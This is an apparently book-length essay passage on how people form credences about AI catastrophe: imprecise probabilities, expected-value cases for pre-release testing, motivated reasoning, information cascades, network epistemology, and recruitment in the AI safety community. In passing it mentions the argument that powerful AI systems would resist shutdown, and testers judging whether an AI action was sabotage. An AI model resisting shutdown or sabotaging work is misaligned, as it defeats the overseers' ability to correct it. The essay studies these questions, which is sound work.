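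This dispute is unresolved, but it matters less for AI than it might seem. Even if only one credence is correct, nobody knows how to calculate it, so it is hard to justify being confident that one's own is right. And permissivism doesn't excuse a credence that would rise with bad news but never fall with good news. It is also awkward for anyone who thinks that all her opponents are irrational, because they may be applying different but equally reasonable standards. Schoenfield also uses permissivism to defend beliefs that people owe to their upbringing.

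### Acting on a 5% credence

Clifford considered a shipowner who says he is certain his ship is sound but will have it examined anyway. He agreed that the man has a duty to have it examined, though he doubted that anyone with a settled belief would inspect the ship fairly. He also accepted that people sometimes have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, because acting is often how they get better evidence. So Clifford, though a strict critic of premature belief, did not think people must wait for proof before taking precautions.

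In public debate, people easily forget that even a small chance of disaster can justify concern. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* quotes a writer who complains that early news coverage of the coronavirus described public concern as panic. He argues that if journalists thought there was a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic, they should have made that chance the headline.

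How much evidence is enough also depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, and Magnus thinks James's point about risking error amounts to the same argument when it is applied to science. Richard Rudner gave it a classic statement in 1953. A scientist who declares that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison needs stronger evidence than an inspector who declares that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because people could die if the scientist is wrong. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of rat liver, and if they routinely called doubtful cases harmless, a dangerous chemical would look safe. Researchers who test AI models face similar choices when they must record a strange action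 as either sabotage or an honest mistake.

Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, since they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. This doesn't fully answer Douglas, because someone has to classify the slides before anyone can calculate a probability. But Jeffrey was right to separate how likely something is from how to act on it. The horror of extinction is a reason to take precautions on less evidence, but it isn't evidence that extinction will happen, and fear of it shouldn't raise anyone's credence.

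A simple calculation shows how a precaution can be worthwhile even when the danger probably isn't real. Suppose a government could require a year of extra testing before anyone trains a more powerful system. The delay would postpone medical advances that would have saved 10 million lives. The government's credence in a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people is 5%, and it thinks the testing would prevent one in ten such catastrophes. The expected number of lives saved is

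0.05 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 40 million.

That is four times the cost, so the government should require the tests even though it is 95% sure that no catastrophe would happen without them. The tests break even at a credence of 10 million ÷ (0.1 × 8 billion), or 1.25%. So someone who thinks the matter is urgent doesn't need to claim certainty.

The result depends just as much on how well the precaution works. If the tests prevented only one catastrophe in fifty, they would save 8 million lives in expectation and lose 10 million. If the delay let a less careful developer take the lead, the tests could even make a catastrophe more likely. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% might therefore reasonably oppose a pause that someone who puts it at 5% supports.

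The argument also becomes suspicious when the probability is tiny and the stakes have no limit. Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because any chance of infinite happiness is worth a finite sacrifice. James noticed that any prophet who promised enough could use the same reasoning. If the harm of extinction includes the loss of every life that might ever exist, as some people think, then a one-in-a-billion chance of it could outweigh almost anything else. The calculation at 5% does not depend on that assumption, because it counts only people alive now.

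### A range in place of a number

Many people would feel dishonest giving a single probability of AI catastrophe. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, quotes Isaac Levi's view that an exact number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" when the evidence is thin. Those who agree can use an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities. For AI catastrophe, the set might run from 1% to 30%. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, a person who learns something new updates every probability in the set. Suppose she sees a test result that is three times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't. The bottom of her range then rises from 1% to about 3%, and the top from 30% to about 56%.

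The range reflects thin evidence more accurately, but it is harder to use. At 1%, the year of testing would save 8 million lives in expectation and lose 10 million, so the government should not require it. At 30%, it would save 240 million, so the government should. Levi's rule permits any option that is best according to at least one probability in the set, so here the government may do either. A more cautious rule chooses the option with the least bad worst expected result, which is testing. But the worst results occur at 30%, so the decision depends on the top of the range, and anyone who can raise that figure can change the policy. In a doctoral thesis that considered the use of such rules in climate decisions, Seamus Bradley came to the largely negative conclusion that deciding under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult.

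Elga goes further and argues that rational people should have exact credences. His argument uses two bets, with stakes adapted here to this range. Suppose someone's credence that an AI accident will kill a thousand people within ten years runs from 1% to 30%. The first bet pays her $95 if the accident happens and costs her $5 if it doesn't. The second costs her $90 if it happens and pays her $10 if it doesn't. The first is a bad bet at 1% and the second is a bad bet at 30%, so it seems she may turn down each one. Yet if she took both, she would gain $5 whatever happened. Some defenders of imprecise credences reply that she should plan the two choices together. This seems reasonable when she knows both bets are coming, but governments seldom know which choices they will face next.

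### Should governments use extinction probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, go further than the defenders of ranges and argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on these estimates at all. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and they think nobody can justify any particular estimate of extinction by AI. They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability.

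Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no comparable record exists for superintelligent systems. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal argues that a trend based on deaths AI has already caused would probably suggest a very low risk, but would describe today's systems, not the future ones that worry people. Theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them work out how often larger ones occur and how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no theory that good for technological progress or for losing control of AI.

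That leaves the forecasters' own judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show whose estimates of rare events to trust, because exaggerating those estimates barely changes a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better.

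Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that policymakers understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times smaller.

This is a strong case against treating 3% as a measurement, but a weaker one for any particular policy, because a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do. In the testing example, a government that lets development go ahead because it distrusts all the figures acts just as it would if it put the risk below 1.25%. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection and argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle and could justify leaving development alone by default,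 but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

They go beyond this principle when they add that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected in the comments that people who find the risk too uncertain to estimate can't be confident of this either. Another commenter pointed out that choosing a policy requires an estimate of what difference it would make, which a single p(doom) doesn't provide. With asteroids, one can first ask what would happen if nobody intervened. AI has no such baseline, since companies make their systems more controllable as part of building a product that people want. The commenter thought this made probabilities useless for AI policy. The lack of a baseline certainly makes them harder to use, and in the testing example the guess that tests would prevent one catastrophe in ten matters as much as the 5%.

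Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible. The reader who raised the first objection asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Someone with a range of estimates can sometimes meet both concerns without settling on a number. If a measure prevented the same tenth of catastrophes but led to 1 million lives being lost, it would save more lives than were lost, in expectation, at any credence above 0.125%. Someone whose range ran from 1% to 30% should support it, and so should someone who accepted the superforecasters' median. If the measure led to 300 million lives being lost, the threshold would be 37.5%, and the person with the range should reject it. For measures between these extremes, such as the year of testing, her choice depends on which part of the range she takes more seriously.

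## How can interests and group life make people more confident than their evidence allows?

The evidence about AI catastrophe is thin, so a person who takes it seriously might settle on a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 30%. Many people in the dispute are far more certain, in one direction or the other. Some of this extra confidence can come from what people want to believe or what their groups reward them for believing. Groups of honest and careful people can also become too confident because of who joins them and how opinions spread among members.

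### Wanting a particular answer

William Clifford's shipowner talked himself into trusting an unsafe ship. Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) reviews psychology experiments on how people do this. Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer.

Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, and accept the unwelcome answer if they can't. They search their memories for facts and rules of reasoning that support the conclusion they want. They don't notice that the search is one-sided, because each thing they find may be true and relevant. If they had wanted the opposite conclusion, they would have found other facts and might have justified it instead. In one set of experiments, researchers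 led some students to think that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The first group were quicker to remember times when they had behaved like introverts, but the extraverts among them still described themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did.

It is hard to prove that a wish caused a belief. In a 1965 study, smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did, but they may have thought smoking fairly safe before they read it. Kunda designed an experiment to separate the effect of wishes from that of earlier beliefs. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Among the women, heavy caffeine consumers found the article less convincing than light consumers did. There was no such difference among the men, who presumably had similar earlier beliefs about caffeine. The difference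 among the women appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious, which suggests that they doubted it because they had something to lose if it was true.

Kunda gives the direction of this effect but not its size, and her argument holds only if men and women who drink a lot of coffee start with similar beliefs about it. Later experiments support her interpretation. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, found that people tended to produce self-serving theories of success only when the experiment put pressure on their self-esteem. Since the researchers controlled the pressure, differences in earlier beliefs are a less likely explanation.

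Careful reading does not reliably protect people from bias. In another caffeine experiment, some people read that caffeine made a serious disease worse and others read that it slowed the disease. Whichever result they read, people with a reason to dislike it listed fewer strengths in the study's methods. They had read closely enough to tell the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones, but they rated all of them lower.

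People can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, so motivated reasoning can sway beliefs most when a question is unsettled. A developer who wants to release a model can find respectable arguments that it is safe enough, and a campaigner who gave up a career to oppose it can find respectable arguments against that. People who are alarmed about AI can engage in motivated reasoning even though hardly anyone wants humanity to die out. Kunda's definition covers any preference about the outcome of reasoning, including wanting to have been right for the past 20 years or wanting one's work to matter.

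Accuracy goals sometimes help. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, people relied less on first impressions if they were told, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgements. Telling them afterwards made no difference. But Kunda suspected that higher stakes could increase bias in people who already want a particular answer, because they would work harder to justify it. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote. If she was right, the importance of AI catastrophe doesn't guarantee that people will think about it fairly.

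### Beliefs that a group rewards

Kunda's coffee drinkers had a private reason to doubt the article, but the philosopher Daniel Williams thinks that many badly supported beliefs have more to do with other people. In Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), he explains that people depend heavily on the impression they make on others, who judge them partly by their beliefs. A belief can therefore bring rewards whether or not it is true. Williams calls such beliefs socially adaptive.

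People benefit from spreading some beliefs. The founder of an AI company has to persuade investors, regulators and recruits that the company can handle the technology, which is easier if he believes it himself. Other beliefs show what sort of person someone is and whose side they are on. A member of a campaign against AI development may seem half-hearted if she puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, while an employee of a company racing to release its next model may seem disloyal if he puts it at 40%. Neither has to lie to fit in, because the estimate their group prefers can gradually come to seem more plausible to them.

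Williams adds that groups reward members for the hard work of justifying what the others want to believe, and shun those who challenge it. This weakens the limit that Kunda found. A person on her own may have to give up the conclusion she wants because she can't build a convincing case for it, but a member of a large community can borrow a case that cleverer people have spent years improving.

Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling* discusses the objection that nobody can observe another person's beliefs, so it seems people could get the same rewards by saying the right things while privately holding more accurate beliefs. A natural reply is that pretending is tiring and risky, and that sincere people are usually more convincing. In *Socially adaptive belief*, Williams also describes the process as unconscious, so people don't choose between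 pretending and believing.

He defends this hypothesis mainly on theoretical grounds, and by showing that it would explain several known phenomena, including identity-protective cognition, in which people resist evidence that threatens their standing in a group. That is weaker support than an experiment like Kunda's. The hypothesis is also easy to overuse, because almost any belief a group shares will win its members some approval. Astronomers would think less of a colleague who believed in a flat Earth, but their own belief that it is round is still well founded. It would be stronger evidence if people's estimates changed when their rewards did, for instance after they left a company or someone started paying them for accuracy.

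### Who joins a field

Suppose many people have read the same papers about AI catastrophe. None of them wants a particular answer or fears disapproval, but they weigh the papers differently, as permissivists think reasonable people may. Their median credence is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and the natural logarithms of their odds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two thirds of them then have credences between 1% and 19%.

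People whose credence is above 20%, about 15% of the population, find the problem urgent and join a field that works on preventing catastrophe. Their median credence is 31%. People whose credence is below 2%, about 26% of the population, join a different field, where they build AI without worrying much about extinction. Their median is 1%. Everyone in between does something else. A journalist who surveyed both fields would find that specialists in the first considered the danger about thirty times as likely as specialists in the second did. Yet nobody in either field has evidence that others lack, and nobody changed their mind after joining.

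Selection also hides the effect of new evidence. Suppose a result triples everyone's estimate of the odds of catastrophe, and people then sort themselves again by the same thresholds.

| Group | Share of population before | Median credence before | Share of population after | Median credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field that works on preventing catastrophe | 15% | 31% | 38% | 37% |
| Whole population | 100% | 5% | 100% | 14% |
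| Field that builds AI without much worry | 26% | 1.0% | 9% | 1.2% |

The result nearly triples the typical person's credence, but the medians of the two fields hardly change. The first field gains many members with credences just above 20%, and the second loses the members who were least sure that there was nothing to fear. An observer who followed only what specialists say would conclude that the evidence had changed very little, and would learn more by counting the people in each field.

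In reality, people also choose jobs for the salary, the city or the colleagues, and they don't change careers after every new paper, so the sorting would be weaker and the gap between the fields smaller. The example also assumes that specialists know no more than other people. Some researchers may have joined a field because they noticed something others missed, or learned it after joining, in which case their median would deserve extra weight. The calculation shows only that a large gap between two fields can arise without any difference in evidence, so the gap alone is not a sign that either field has discovered something.

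### One argument heard ten times

Imagine a newcomer to an AI safety group who starts with a credence of 5%. Over lunch, a colleague explains that almost any goal would give a powerful system a reason to resist being shut down. The newcomer decides that this argument doubles the odds of catastrophe, from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, and her credence rises to about 10%. In the following weeks nine more colleagues tell her that they worry for the same reason. If she treats each of them as an independent source and doubles the odds every time, she multiplies them by 2 ten times over:

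(1/19) × 2¹⁰ = 1,024/19.

That is a credence of about 98%. If all ten colleagues took the argument from one essay, she has in effect heard it once, and her credence should have stayed at about 10%.

The same mistake can make people far too calm. A newcomer to a group of sceptics might decide that LeCun's case against large language models halves the odds of catastrophe. Starting from a credence of 5%, the newcomer would end up at about 2.6% after counting the argument once, but at about 0.005%, or roughly 1 in 19,000, after counting it ten times.

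Repetition sometimes adds evidence. If each of the ten colleagues had looked for a flaw in the argument on their own and found none, that would be a reason to trust it more, though a much weaker one than ten separate arguments would be. But people seldom remember where they first met an idea, and they rephrase it in their own words, so ten versions of one argument can sound like ten arguments. The argument can even return to the person who started it. A researcher who persuades a friend in the spring and hears the same concern from the friend's student in the autumn may take it as independent confirmation.

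### Following those who went first

A group can also lose its members' private information when everyone reasons correctly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this happens when people decide one after another and see what others did, but not why. In the paper's example, a journal referee learns that another journal has already rejected the manuscript under review. The referee can't judge its quality perfectly, so the news makes a second rejection more likely, and a third referee who knows of both rejections has even more reason to reject it.

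Suppose instead that researchers must decide one at a time, in public, whether to sign an open letter warning of AI catastrophe. At the start, the warning is equally likely to be justified or unjustified. Each researcher wants to sign only if it is justified, and has done private reading that points to the right answer 60% of the time.

The first researcher has only her own reading to go on, so she signs if it supports the warning. The second can infer from her signature that her reading supported it. If his own reading does too, he also signs. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and he tosses a coin.

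The third researcher sees two signatures, but her own reading goes against the warning and cancels out the first signature. The second signature is still slightly informative, even though it may have been the result of a coin toss. After a first signature, the second researcher signs 80% of the time if the warning is justified and 70% of the time if it isn't. The odds that the warning is justified are therefore 8 to 7, or 53%, so the third researcher signs. She would also have signed if her reading had supported the warning, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her signature. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. This is an information cascade, a sequence in which people follow earlier choices and their own information no longer reaches the group.

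If the warning is justified, the first two researchers both sign in 48% of cases, which starts a correct cascade, and both decline in 28%, which starts a wrong one. In the remaining 24% they split, and the third researcher starts afresh as if she were the first. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is less than one in a thousand. When the private information is right with probability *p*, the share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is

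(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

When each person is right 60% of the time, 36.8% of cascades are wrong. Better information lowers that share, but it is still 14% when each person is right 80% of the time. The share also depends on how people break ties. If the second researcher always trusted his own reading instead of tossing a coin, about 31% of cascades would be wrong at 60% accuracy.

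So a thousand researchers who sign in turn are right only 63% of the time, hardly better than one researcher relying on her own reading. If just 101 of them had revealed their own readings, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. A cascade can also run the other way. If the first two researchers decline to sign, nobody after them signs, however worrying their private reading is, and the field looks calm even though many of its members have doubts.

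Researchers who understand the model would know that a thousand signatures justify a credence of only 63%. The overconfidence comes from observers, or from researchers who mistake the signatures for a thousand independent judgements.

A cascade is also easy to break, because one well-informed dissenter can reverse it. Suppose the next person in line is a specialist whose reading everyone knows to be right 80% of the time, and she declines to sign. The researchers after her should then put the chance that the warning is justified at 30%. Even a researcher whose own reading supports the warning gets only to 39%, so he declines too, as does everyone after him. Bikhchandani and colleagues saw this fragility as the main advantage of their theory, because it could explain sudden changes of fashion and opinion. Punishing dissenters, by contrast, produces a rigid conformity that small shocks can't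 break. Cascades could therefore help explain why opinion about AI risk sometimes shifts within months, but they are a poor explanation of a view that has survived years of contrary evidence.

People who argue about AI usually give reasons as well as verdicts, which makes a pure cascade less likely. The model fits best when people see only what others chose, such as a signature, a resignation or a new job. Having everyone in a group write down an estimate before anyone speaks can help show what its members think.

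### Can researchers talk to one another too much?

Even if cascades arise because people hide their evidence, a community that shares all its results does not always do better, as the philosopher Kevin Zollman found in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). He imagines four medical researchers who can use either an old treatment, which they understand well, or a new one that might be better or worse. They start with credences of 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% that the new treatment is better, and each uses the treatment she prefers, so two of them test the new one. The new treatment is better, but each of the two gets a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

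When the four share these results, their credences fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all now prefer the old treatment, and since further work on it gives them no evidence about the new one, they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results in a row is 16%, so this would not be very unusual. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would still have been about 56%, and she would have run another trial of the new treatment. Better results might then have persuaded the others to return to it.

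Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In the cycle, researchers sit in a ring and see only their two neighbours' results. In the complete network, everyone sees all the results. The cycle settled on the better treatment more often, but the complete network reached it much faster. A third arrangement, in which one member of the ring also shares results with everybody, fell in between. He also tested every possible network of up to six researchers, and those with fewer links were generally more reliable but slower. In the sparse networks, a run of unlucky results discouraged a few people while others carried on testing.

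Zollman believed that this ranking would hold whatever numbers he put into the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with a wider range of numbers for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that sparse communication helped in only a small part of that range. Zollman had used success rates of 50% for the old treatment and 50.1% for the new one, which are very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each ran a thousand trials per round, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups gained little from sparse communication even when the treatments were nearly equal. With 100 researchers, the cycle found the better treatment in every run and the complete network in 99.12% of runs, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete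 network took 20.

Sparse communication therefore helps when a question is hard, with few researchers, little data and only a small difference between the options. Rosenstock and colleagues don't know how many real communities are in that position. They mention two experiments with some evidence of a similar effect. In one, less connected groups of people seemed to do better at searching for high payoffs in a difficult landscape. But Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to deal with a shortage of data by hiding some of it. A community can get the same protection if some members stubbornly keep testing the unpopular option, or if everyone agrees to collect a set amount of data before drawing a conclusion.

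Other changes to the model lead to different conclusions. Rosenstock and colleagues cite work by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some members simply try to win the others over to their view. In that version, better connected communities do better. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) adds a propagandist who misleads policymakers by passing on a biased sample of real results. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) considers researchers who treat one another's evidence as uncertain, as some did in a dispute over Lyme disease. Zollman concluded in a later paper, *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (2012), that more contact between people who disagree can bring them closer to each other and to the truth, but doesn't always do so.

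Some AI research resembles Zollman's medical example. A few teams might try a new method for detecting deception in AI models, get two disappointing results, and drop it before anyone knows whether it works. The larger dispute about catastrophe is less like this, because nobody can run a thousand trials with a superintelligent system. People in that dispute mostly exchange arguments, whereas the researchers in models like Zollman's exchange trial results, which *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes as providing "at least a very limited notion of 'argument'". When a community constantly discusses such a question, hearing one argument ten times is probably a greater danger than an unlucky run of data.

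## How are beliefs about catastrophe formed in the AI safety community?

The AI safety community is the network of researchers, forums, funders and organisations that formed around preventing AI catastrophe. Its members have argued about this risk for more than twenty years, mostly without experiments that could settle the arguments, so repetition and selective recruitment could easily make them overconfident. They have also studied the risk longer than anyone else and may know things others don't. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. Much of that growth came from deliberate recruiting and training.

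Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how these beliefs form in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). Ahmed explained on Overthink's *Episode 101* that they began in 2022 by looking at whom the FTX Future Fund supported, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large grants through it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their work as an ethnography, a close study of a group's everyday practices. According to an announcement by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they analysed four sites: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

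Ahmed and colleagues mainly argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one self-sustaining community. These groups include effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the practices that build the community and those that produce its claims about AI reinforce each other. For example, a forum post can both report a research result and attract a recruit.

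Ahmed thinks much of the concern about AI catastrophe is hype. Her paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power. Its editor, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Critics often complain that AI safety researchers are each other's only reviewers. If that is a weakness in the researchers' work, it is also one in Ahmed's paper. Even so, much of her description of the community matches what its members say about themselves.

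### From a reading group to a job

Ahmed noticed that recruits tended to come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and that they read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. A student who joins a campus reading group might learn the argument for catastrophe in a careful form, along with a vocabulary for discussing it. Students who find the argument far-fetched have little reason to come back. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that academics used to react as if someone were "trying to recruit you to their religion". Other students stay mainly for the company. Ahmed kept meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who told her that they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

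Mira then looks for career advice. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, compares problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs that address them. She learns to treat her estimate of how likely catastrophe is as a reason to choose one career over another. A friend with the same estimate might choose a different career because she cares more about global poverty or sees no way she could help with AI. So this step selects people for their values and skills as well as their beliefs.

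The people who advise Mira are probably not typical of those who have considered the question. 80,000 Hours calls "dedication to the cause" critical for anyone who wants to recruit and train people, because those who are committed find it easier to inspire others. Any movement might give the same advice, but it means that newcomers will often meet the most convinced members first. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post, jokingly refers to a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which someone who brings in two people like herself has doubled her impact. It adds that if everyone followed this argument, nobody would do the research.

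On the forums, Mira learns which objections members think they have already answered and how to write so that they take her seriously. Transformer describes the discussions on LessWrong and the more selective AI Alignment Forum as detailed, quick and in good faith. To join the Alignment Forum, she must first earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in AI alignment alone is not enough. Someone with a strong objection who writes in the style of another discipline may never get members to consider it.

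The AI professor David Krueger reported that safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for not publishing in ordinary academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Academic review would not necessarily serve them better. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. But an outside reviewer would at least be less likely to have read the same things as Mira.

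She also learns to express her beliefs as numbers, such as a p(doom) or a date by which she expects human-level AI. Numbers make vague claims easier to check, but they also make the conversation harder to join for anyone who thinks, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do, that nobody can justify them. Expecting human-level AI soon can also change how people work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects a rapid takeoff within two years may feel there's no time to write papers. In 2024 Ahmed wondered what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when that time was up, between 2027 and 2029.

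Next, Mira applies for a fellowship with ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. If she gets in, her mentor teaches her which problems are worth working on. Most applicants are rejected, many probably for lack of skill or experience, so those who remain should be both more capable and more alarmed than the people who first came to the reading group.

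Knowing people helps Mira when she looks for a job. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team, said that choosing someone he already knows is much easier than vetting "a random person from the internet". Most of the acquaintances an employer hires will have read the same books and attended the same programmes, even though the employer isn't choosing them for their p(doom).

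These steps could produce a strongly alarmed profession even if no one changed their mind. Suppose 1,000 students attend a first meeting, and 200 of them already think the danger is urgent. At each of four later steps, 60% of the students with that view continue, but only 30% of the others do. About 26 students from the first group and 6 from the second reach the end, so the share who think the danger is urgent rises from a fifth to four fifths.

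Some people change their minds, in both directions, because of what they read. Ahmed and colleagues describe the AI safety community's practices, but their description doesn't show how much of the community's agreement comes from persuasion and how much from selection. To separate the two, a researcher would have to ask students at the first meeting how likely they think catastrophe is, then follow up with all of them, including those who left.

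### What members disagree about

People who complete this path still disagree widely. The forum post *aog's Shortform* describes two influential clusters. One includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, LessWrong and the campaign group PauseAI, whose members have a high p(doom) and want to pause or stop AI development. The other includes the AI company Anthropic, the research nonprofit Redwood, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. This second cluster concentrates on technical safety methods for AI roughly like today's. People in the first cluster may think Anthropic is making a catastrophe more likely, even though people in the second may work there to prevent one.

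Selection would produce roughly this pattern, because to stay on Mira's path a person only has to think that the problem deserves a career, and she can think that whether she puts the risk at 5% or 95%. People who find the danger negligible therefore drop out, but those who remain can still disagree widely. Their disagreement is good evidence against the claim that the community imposes one opinion on its members, but weaker evidence against the claim that it lacks people who think catastrophe is very unlikely.

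Events also affect what the community discusses. *From Paperclips to Bombs* classified posts by the kind of risk they discussed and found a shift towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and a smaller shift after GPT-4. Most writers discussed the whole range of risks, so the change didn't come from writers splitting into camps. The study measured what people wrote about, and members could have changed topics without changing their estimates of the risks.

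### Contact with AI ethics researchers

A community that selects its members in this way might still correct its mistakes if those members worked closely with people who see AI differently, such as researchers in AI ethics. These researchers study harms that AI already causes, including biased hiring software and wrongful arrests based on face recognition.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers. They scored each paper and author by the share of matching terms that came from the safety list. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links were between two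 safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

The 83.1% of links that stay within one field is well above chance. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, about half of the links would have stayed within one, judging by Roytburg and Miller's separate percentages for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%). But those percentages combine to 83.1% only if every link counts as safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, with no category for authors who do both. About 51% of the authors in the network had matches from both lists. The calculation must either leave them out or assign each of them to one field, and both choices hide a good deal of mixing.

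Roytburg and Miller's second headline finding is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, and it would exist without any divide between the fields. Better evidence of separation is that chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

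The sample is also a poor match for the community Mira joined. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that its newest work often appears in preprints and blog posts, which Roytburg and Miller excluded. An engineer who makes image classifiers harder to fool, on the other hand, could count as a safety researcher without ever thinking about extinction. The word "safety" is also ambiguous. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) contrasts a White House document that used it for problems including discrimination with a Californian bill that used it mainly for mass casualties and huge financial losses.

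Co-authorship also doesn't show what people believe. Two researchers can write a paper together even if one puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 50%, and people who never collaborate can read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 papers from the two fields and found concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in both.

More collaboration with AI ethics researchers might not change many people's estimates of how likely catastrophe is. One of the main objections from AI ethics is that speculative risks draw money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. This objection is about priorities, so someone could accept it and still think catastrophe is quite likely.

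### Which arguments people look for

Even a careful reader can weigh only the arguments that someone has found and passed on. The forecaster Nuño Sempere gives this as a reason to be wary of the case for AI catastrophe, because many more people have worked on developing that case than on finding its flaws.

When more people look for arguments on one side of a question, that side can seem stronger than it is. Suppose a hundred people each look for an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, and five each look for an argument that it won't. Each argument they find has a random persuasiveness between 0 and 1, so neither side has the better case. On average, the best of the hundred arguments will score 0.99 and the best of the five will score 0.83. Someone who compares the best argument on each side will lean towards expecting a catastrophe only because more people were looking for arguments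 that there will be one. In a company where a hundred employees look for reasons to release a model and five look for reasons to wait, the same comparison would favour release.

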